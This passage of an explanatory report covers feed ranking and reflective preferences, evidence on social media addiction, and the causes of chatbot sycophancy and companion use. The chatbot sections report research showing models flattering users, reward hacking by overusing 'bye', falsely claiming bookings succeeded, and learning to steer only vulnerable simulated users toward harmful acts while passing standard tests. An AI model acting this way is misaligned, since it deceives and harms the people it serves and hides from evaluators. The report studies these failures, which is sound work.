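In this case, giving people more of what they said they liked also made them use the product more, so the old ranking had been missing opportunities to increase both satisfaction and engagement. But a company has every reason to adopt and publicize changes that improve both, and much less reason to tell us about changes that would have pleased users but reduced engagement. A video can also match someone's interests perfectly and still be a poor use of their evening.

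Another study from Meta bears on the claim that disappointing products lose their users. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of a large video feed in 18 countries and tried to predict who would return the next day. Using only data on people's past behavior, their model was right 78 percent of the time. Adding people's answers to the question "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve that figure, but adding their answers to a question about how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had seen raised it to 83 percent.

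This finding covers one video and one day, and disappointment might take months to drive someone away. But a live experiment in the same study points in a similar direction. When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted intention to return in the ranking, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 percentage points over 14 days, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03 points. A company that mainly measures return visits may therefore hardly detect an improvement that users appreciate.

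### Should reflective preferences come first?

Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective system's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. This assumption needs a defense, because the guest who reaches for the chips is the same person who wishes they weren't there.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, and second-order desires, which are about what we want to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that he didn't. On Frankfurt's view, if he smokes anyway, he becomes in some sense a bystander to his own behavior. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this distinction to recommender systems. It defines volitional alignment as people acting on desires they endorse, and argues that feeds produce the opposite, volitional misalignment, because they learn from behavior that is weak evidence of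 what people endorse.

Brown gives the example of someone who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. They may enjoy videos of that kind and want more, or they may think them a waste of time but have found this one eye-catching. They may have hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. The feed records twelve seconds in every case. The economist Amartya Sen made the same point about choices in general in the 1970s. Seeing someone light a cigarette doesn't tell us whether they are enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed.

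This establishes that feeds largely cannot detect second-order desires, but Brown goes further and says that they foster misalignment by design. Feeds could still satisfy those desires fairly often without detecting them, so we need some reason to expect a bias toward desires people reject. One possible reason, which Lerman suggests, is that quick emotional reactions are easier for software to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more consistent from person to person. The political tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit fit this account. The small positive result for tweets overall suggests that the bias, if it exists, is far from universal.

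What people say they want on reflection can also be wrong. They may tell a survey that they want more serious news because it sounds better than admitting they like gossip. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by asking 20 young adults to design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants favored accuracy and diversity while leaving room for entertainment, and they judged their feeds more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. The researchers had chosen people whose behavior and stated wishes differed, so the study doesn't show how common the gap is. Designing a feed for someone else may also have its own bias, because people can easily recommend more serious content for others than they would choose for themselves.

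People's behavior sometimes reveals something about them that they haven't recognized. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. The recommendations prompted her to consider the question, and she answered it herself. A system that followed only her stated preferences might never have prompted her to consider it. Brown adds that people can easily misread such signals because they don't know why the software chose what it did. A recommendation might reflect only the neighborhood they live in.

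Considered preferences also don't always favor gentler or fairer feeds. When Milli and colleagues rearranged the tweets by what each person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because people had filtered out tweets from political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers may be getting what they want on reflection, but that doesn't mean it is good for anyone else.

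The feed may also have helped form the preferences people report. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. If these people were then asked what they wanted to see, their answers would still be their own, but would be a less independent test of the feed.

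Many people will object that this approach is paternalistic. If a woman watches celebrity gossip for two hours every night, an engineer or regulator who decides that she doesn't really want to may simply have a low opinion of gossip. Adults have a right to waste their evenings, and other people are often poor judges of what counts as waste. Relying on revealed preference at least respects her choices.

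Appealing to second-order desires is a good reply to the charge of paternalism, because the woman herself judges which of her desires should count. A host who removes the chips because he thinks his guests should eat better is being paternalistic, but he is doing a guest a favor if he moves them because she asked. Similarly, a company that shows the woman less gossip because she said she wanted less is following her wishes. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, since the company has chosen which of her desires to serve without asking her.

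The reply works less well for people who haven't said what they want, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences. A company could use the answers it has to predict everyone else's, as Meta does, but it would be guessing at people's considered wishes and would sometimes take gossip away from someone who was happy with it. Brown would rather have platforms ask users what they want and explain why they see what they see. That leaves the decision to users, but it only helps if they make one. Someone who never changes the settings may be content with her feed or may be watching far more than she would like, and the company's logs could look the same in both cases.

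## Is heavy use of social media an addiction?

People who use an app far more than they would like often say they are addicted to it. Clinicians use "behavioral addiction" more narrowly, for cases in which a person loses control over an activity other than drug use and continues it despite serious harm. Someone who spends two hours a day on TikTok might meet that definition while someone who spends four does not.

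### What the diagnostic manuals recognize

The World Health Organization's international disease classification, ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair family life, education, work or another important area of life, and it normally lasts at least 12 months before a diagnosis. The definition doesn't specify a number of hours played. WHO adds that only a small proportion of players seem to be affected.

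The American Psychiatric Association is more cautious. Its manual, DSM-5, only proposes criteria for internet gaming disorder, which Dunya News' *What is gaming disorder?* describes as a condition the association wants researchers to study further. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out that neither manual has a diagnosis for social media addiction, and Psychiatric Times (2026) noted that this was still true in June. Marc Potenza, an addiction researcher at Yale, says that without agreed criteria, it is hard to decide when a patient's use amounts to an addiction. Psychiatric News reported that presenters at the session where he spoke defined problematic use by the problems it causes rather than by its frequency.

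A condition can exist before a manual lists it. The WHO added gaming disorder after clinics in many parts of the world had set up treatment programs for it. But until clinicians agree on criteria for social media addiction, nobody can say how many people meet them.

### How a cutoff makes an addict

Researchers estimate prevalence with questionnaires instead. The most widely used is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has six questions. These cover preoccupation with social media, needing more of it for the same pleasure, using it to escape bad moods, failing to cut down, distress when it is unavailable, and harm to work or studies. People answer each on a scale from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often").

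In *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) gave this questionnaire to 573 adults in the UK and 474 in the US, then scored the same answers by four rules that researchers commonly use.

| Answers needed to count as addicted | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 on all six questions | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 or 5 on at least four questions | 4.0% | 2.5% |
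| 3 or more on all six questions | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 3 or more on at least four questions | 15.0% | 11.0% |

An answer of 3 means "sometimes," so by the loosest rule a person who sometimes has four of the symptoms and very rarely has the other two is addicted. Cheng and colleagues preferred that rule because it picked out mostly the same people as a statistical method that grouped people by the similarity of their answers and found a high-scoring group in each country. However, the method used the same six answers, so it shows that some people score much higher than others but not that they are ill. The high scorers were several times as likely to have signs of depression, which gives the scale some value as a warning, though depressed people may also turn to social media for relief.

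Estimates of social media addiction across countries vary with how strictly studies define it. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (2021) combined 63 samples totaling 34,798 respondents. The average prevalence was 5 percent in studies with strict rules for classifying someone as addicted, 13 percent with intermediate rules and 25 percent with loose ones.

Other researchers add up the six answers and choose a threshold out of 30. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses 18 but acknowledges that no cutoff has universal support. *Prevalence and factors associated with social media addiction among undergraduate students* uses 19 for addiction and 24 for a disorder. Some researchers base the threshold on their sample instead. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*, which uses a different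 questionnaire in Omani schools, puts everyone at or above the 75th percentile in the "high addiction" group. That method labels about a quarter of any group, however little its members use social media. The researchers warn that the label is not a diagnosis, but a reader who sees only the percentage could easily mistake it for one.

### Addicted, or in the habit?

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 US Instagram users, average age 44, to compare how many thought they were addicted with how many had symptoms of addiction. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18 percent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, and 5 percent agreed substantially. Only 2 percent, or about eight people, had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

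Anderson and Wood think that most excessive use is habit. People act on habits more or less automatically in familiar settings, for example by opening Instagram when they get into bed. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), says that scrolling in bed every night is a habit, but that it has become a need if a night without it leaves the person restless or irritable. The distinction matters in practice because someone with a habit may only have to turn off notifications or put the phone out of sight.

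Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage leads people to overestimate their addiction. They found 4,383 US articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit." In their experiment with 824 other Instagram users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The label may therefore discourage people from trying to change. However, the experiment measured feelings right after the prompt and didn't test whether people went on to use Instagram more.

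Like any such estimate, the 2 percent figure depends on the cutoff and on who took part. In Cheng and colleagues' UK sample, adults under 35 were about four times as likely to count as addicted as those aged 50 to 65. Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, wants researchers to repeat the study with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón reports that clinicians are already seeing very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Clinicians see the worst cases, which a survey of middle-aged adults will mostly miss, so the 2 percent figure and Rincón's report may both be accurate.

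### Compulsion and hours of use

If addiction differs from heavy use, signs of compulsion should predict harm better than hours of use do. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,285 US children who were 9 or 10 when the study began. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions about addictive use. Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time, Linked to Youth* lists the signs of addictive use as feeling unable to stop, distress when not using a device, and using it to escape from problems. The researchers grouped the children by how their answers changed over time.

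Nearly a third of the children showed increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from the age of 11. Those whose addictive use of social media increased were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behavior as those whose use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict any of the outcomes. The Star's *Real risk to youth mental health is ‘addictive use’, not screen time* (2025) reports that at about age 14, 5.1 percent of all the children had shown suicidal behavior, such as an attempt or preparation for one, and 17.9 percent had had suicidal thoughts. With rates that low, a doubled risk still means that roughly nine in ten children in the higher-risk group had shown no suicidal behavior.

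This comparison is unfair because the researchers measured screen time when the children were about 10, before many of them would have had social media accounts, but measured addictive use up to the year in which they assessed the children's mental health. Other analyses of the same group of children did find links with screen time. *Screen time and mental health* reports that it predicted later symptoms, most notably of depression and conduct problems, and *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* found that social media use was associated with depression, especially among heavy users.

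It is also unclear what causes what. Amy Orben, a Cambridge researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, suggested that poor self-control could produce both compulsive use and poor mental health. Lisa Henderson, a psychologist at York, noted that unhappy children may turn to screens and then become unhappier. The questions also partly build in the connection, since only a child with problems can report using a phone to escape them. More than 40 percent of the children fell into the "high addictive use" group for video games, so that category can't mean the same thing as gaming disorder, which WHO considers uncommon.

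The neurological evidence for social media addiction is disputed. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that excessive social media use can have neurological effects similar to those of substance abuse, according to Nautilus. But Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, as saying there is no clear neurological criterion for such an addiction. She adds that some researchers consider the evidence of neurological dependency weak, inconsistent and unreplicated.

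Brain scans can show that reward circuitry responds to a like on a photo, but it also responds to food and friendship, so the response alone doesn't separate craving from ordinary interest. If a single set of scans shows that heavy users' brains differ from light users', the difference may have existed before they started using social media. To show that social media caused the difference, researchers would need to scan people before and after a change in use, preferably one assigned at random. They would still have to connect the difference to the loss of control and harm in daily life that define addiction.

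### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists can avoid some of these difficulties because their definition of addiction doesn't require an illness. It combines habit formation, in which using something now increases demand for it later, with self-control problems, in which people consume more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation alone can be harmless or even useful. For example, temporary incentives have had lasting effects on exercise and hand washing.

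In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured both components in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They averaged 153 minutes a day on these, including 44 minutes in browsers, so the experiment covered more than social media.

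To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 39 percent. The payments then stopped, so both groups again had the same incentives. If past use had no influence on present use, the gap should have closed at once. But the group that had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Their craving might have weakened, but they might also have found other things to do, or lost touch with online friends who had kept them coming back.

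To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override a limit they reached. Someone who expects to stick to her plans for tomorrow has no reason to set such limits. Yet 89 percent set limits tight enough to matter, without being paid to, and 78 percent still had them at the end of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

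Participants also predicted their app use fairly accurately. Those with neither payments nor limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. Most participants could foresee the problem and still wanted help to avoid it, which bears on the argument of Yudkowsky's commenters that people who know a temptation is too strong can stay away from it.

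### How much use comes from poor self-control?

Allcott and colleagues used a model to work out what the two results imply together. From the way the effect of the payments faded, they estimated that an extra minute of use a day in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. For someone who uses the apps an extra minute every day, these leftover effects add up to about 0.49 minutes. The additional 0.49 minutes then strengthen the habit too, so the total is

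1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … = 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 2 minutes.

Habit roughly doubles the effect of temptation in the long run. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, which implies a long-run effect of 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 of the 153 minutes of daily use. Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This is a share of time and doesn't mean that 31 percent of users are addicted.

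The payments also allow a rough estimate of the cost. An offer of $2.50 an hour made people give up 56 minutes a day. If the response is proportional, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would make them give up the 24.3 minutes that the limits removed. The least valuable of those minutes therefore costs the user $1.09 an hour more than it is worth to her, and the most valuable costs her almost nothing extra. Averaging the two gives a loss of

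½ × $1.09 × 24.3/60 ≈ $0.22 a day.

In *Digital addiction*, a later brief for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that this adds up to $20.3 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. By this measure, people can overuse social media and still be better off than they would be without it.

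The 31 percent figure is less certain than the observed 16 percent reduction, because about half of it comes from the model. Under the model, the effect of the limits should also have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. However, most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave higher figures. They studied adult volunteers during the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the tool would probably have had a smaller effect without that guidance.

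Individuals differ widely from the average. The 2026 brief attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Cutting back also improved people's mood less than one might expect from treating an addiction. The payments raised a broad measure of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change detectably.

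### Is "addiction" the right word?

Many psychologists object that calling heavy use an addiction treats ordinary habits as an illness, and the payment experiment gives them some support. People who cut their use by more than a third for $2.50 an hour evidently have some control over it. Smokers also respond to prices, so this doesn't rule out addiction, but it makes widespread compulsion hard to believe.

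Loss of control can be common and harmful without being a disorder. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, social media was among the things people most often said they did too much or too little of, along with exercising, saving for retirement and eating unhealthy food. A company that made its money by tempting someone to spend could do him real harm, even though few would call a person who saves too little mentally ill. The claim that people can't easily stop depends more on this ordinary loss of control than on whether anyone qualifies for a diagnosis. The experiment supports a moderate version of the claim, that most people can cut back but have trouble doing so on their own.

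The dispute became public in 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the design of their platforms. A commentary described in Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* warned that social media can lead people to lose jobs, strain their relationships and change their brains in ways that resemble substance abuse, although scientists remain divided. The commentary considers "addiction" a legal and rhetorical term rather than a medical one because the condition is not officially recognized. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* notes that some research has found effects roughly comparable to those of gambling, but that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who don't use it.

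Nesi thinks that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite severe impairment, and the wrong word for the vast majority of users, including children. Techdirt quotes her in its case against the verdicts, but she argues that a narrow definition strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. If every heavy user is an addict, she says, attention shifts from the design of the product to the diagnosis of the individual. Her approach works well for the severe cases, where the harm is easiest to recognize, but it leaves out the much larger number of people who lose half an hour a day that they would rather have kept and who wouldn't need clinical treatment.

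## Why would a chatbot learn to please its user rather than help?

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that people have already written, a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can affect what it tells people. The main worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. The usual explanation is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. Recent evidence supports part of this explanation, but sycophancy has other causes too.

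### From ratings to behavior

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then train it on examples of good replies. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

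A common type of reward model assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user makes a mistake, and 60 percent of the time raters prefer a reply that agrees with the mistake to one that corrects it. The agreeing reply must then score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, more than the correction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed how training can turn this mild preference into a strong tendency. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the optimization. In the example, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. If the model agreed with the mistake 20 percent of the time before this stage, the result is:

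| Strength of optimization (β) | Chance of agreeing with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, training at β = 5 would cut agreement to 3 percent. Whether training raises or lowers agreement therefore depends on which reply the reward model favors. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40 percent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

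Raters usually judge a reply soon after reading it, when encouragement already feels good but bad advice may be weeks from causing trouble. Checking facts also takes effort, and raters may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when people rate replies to their own prompts, but they didn't test this.

### Paid raters, users and return visits

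Paid raters follow guidelines and usually have no personal stake in the answer. Users know what they wanted, and their feedback costs the company nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Meta to train on that feedback directly. Meta AI users can attach a heart to a chatbot reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

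In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Its tone was more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16 percent. A version that gave hearts a third as much weight received 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent.

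The chatbot also learned to overuse the word "bye." People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily tuned version used it in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.72 percent, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, but it would tend to shorten conversations, so training for approval can evidently conflict with training for time spent.

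Developers could also train a chatbot for retention. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8 percent higher. They warned that retention itself is hard to predict from individual replies. As with feeds, developers who trained for retention would also count people who return out of dependence as a success.

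Training on users' feedback carries another risk. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, but it may have stored a lot about a user, including what that user likes to hear.

### Manipulation of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how badly such training could go wrong. Language models stood in for real users and rated the replies according to the researchers' prompts. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it to imitate those with the best ratings and avoid those with the worst.

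They tried four settings, and harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot told a chef who had previously overdosed on heroin that taking a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The chatbot told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary.
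- **Advice.** Users were unsure about doing something risky, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.
- **Politics.** Users rewarded agreement, and the chatbot learned to endorse even political violence.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with everyone else. In one comparison, a man named Mateo said he had yelled at his sous chef, snapped at his wife and wanted to control his anger. When the chatbot's notes described him as independent, it praised his courage and offered to help him explore the causes. When the notes described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

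Such notes made the vulnerable users easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot could still learn to target them from subtle differences in their first messages, although they were sometimes harder to distinguish from the other users.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began to talk people out of booking, for example by warning someone interested in a film festival that subtitles can be tiring.

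Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found no difference between the manipulative chatbots and the original, and found none at all when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores of chatbots that were still harmful in therapy conversations. The tests used general prompts, which were unlikely to trigger behavior aimed at a few people.

Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what to reward, so it isn't very surprising that the chatbot learned to provide it. It is more worrying that such a small minority of users was enough and that the usual tests missed the problem. Nobody knows how many real users would reward advice this bad. The researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks, where models learned to convince real raters that wrong answers were right.

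### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

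OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed the model's memory and its use of recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' response and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the update's behavior had convinced OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

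OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the clearest real case of people's immediate approval misleading a developer. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Are human ratings to blame?

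Models often become sycophantic before they are trained on anyone's ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of training on example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

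These results may not apply to larger models. In addition, larger models wrote many of the example replies. Those models had been through preference training, so their replies may have passed on some of the influence of human ratings.

People who rate replies show only a weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that people chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right. But when users made unsound claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on replies. In a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such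 claims.

Developers also use AI models as raters, and these can introduce flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small model trained on rules like these agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under rules that favored the opposite values. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

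### Do people prefer flattery?

When people can compare chatbots, many choose the flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

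People may also like a chatbot more while learning less from it. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. A popular chatbot with its default settings had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

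Flattery can also change how people treat others. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, Lee (2026) summarizes experiments by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more certain they were right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 percent. They still trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

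People who prefer flattery don't necessarily have longer conversations with a chatbot that provides it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users trusted an "objective" chatbot less than an ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) but exchanged slightly more messages with it (3.57 against 3.38 per discussion). They also rated the objective chatbot lowest for respect, so they may have disliked its manner as well as its disagreement.

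### How much have developers reduced it?

People also pay for chatbots to do work that has to be correct. A programmer whose code crashes soon learns that the chatbot's praise was undeserved, and may switch to a competitor. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users have complained that they can't trust a model that agrees with every correction they make, though others welcomed its support. The pressure to be accurate should be weaker for personal advice, because someone who wrongly blames a friend for a quarrel may never find out.

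After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to train its models away from sycophancy and to test for it before each release. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that would stop preference training from increasing sycophancy. The developer penalizes each reply that agrees with a false claim, which in the example above would mean subtracting 0.41 points. This requires detecting agreement reliably, and a chatbot could learn to endorse a claim in ways that the detector misses. Instructions also helped in a Georgia Tech simulation reported by Lee, where telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced replies that supported delusions by 73.8 percent.

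Results depend heavily on the test. The Stanford research gave 11 models about 2,000 online stories in which most human readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which just asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers 46 percent of the time. It also warns that many tests rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perceptions.

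Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from several developers the same set of messages and used an automated judge to count how often each model endorsed something it should have questioned. The judge agreed with human labels about 92 percent of the time. The models' sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, so very low sycophancy is achievable, at least on this test, but far from universal. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent from those who seemed open to it.

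Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made all 14 models more sycophantic, raising the average rate by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were adapting to the particular user. The users were synthetic and each model wrote only one reply per message, so these figures don't show how often chatbots flatter real people over a long conversation.

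## What do companion chatbots do to the people who use them?

Most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT rather than an app built for companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8 percent who did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Among that third, 68 percent had used a general-purpose assistant and 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship.

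Companion use is more common among young people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Part of the gap between the two countries may come from what each survey counted as a companion. Personal conversations are a small part of how people use general-purpose assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

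General-purpose chatbots have also become more relationship-seeking. They do more to build a bond with the user, for example by claiming feelings, talking about themselves or showing personal interest. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another AI model score how relationship-seeking the replies were, from 1 to 10. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. Training on users' approval could produce this trend, but so could a decision by companies to make their chatbots friendlier.

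### Setting the dose

To find out what this behavior does to people, Kirk and colleagues varied it the way a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers changed these numbers with a steering vector, a list of the same length that they added at one layer:

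new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the chatbot is warm and sociable, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual.

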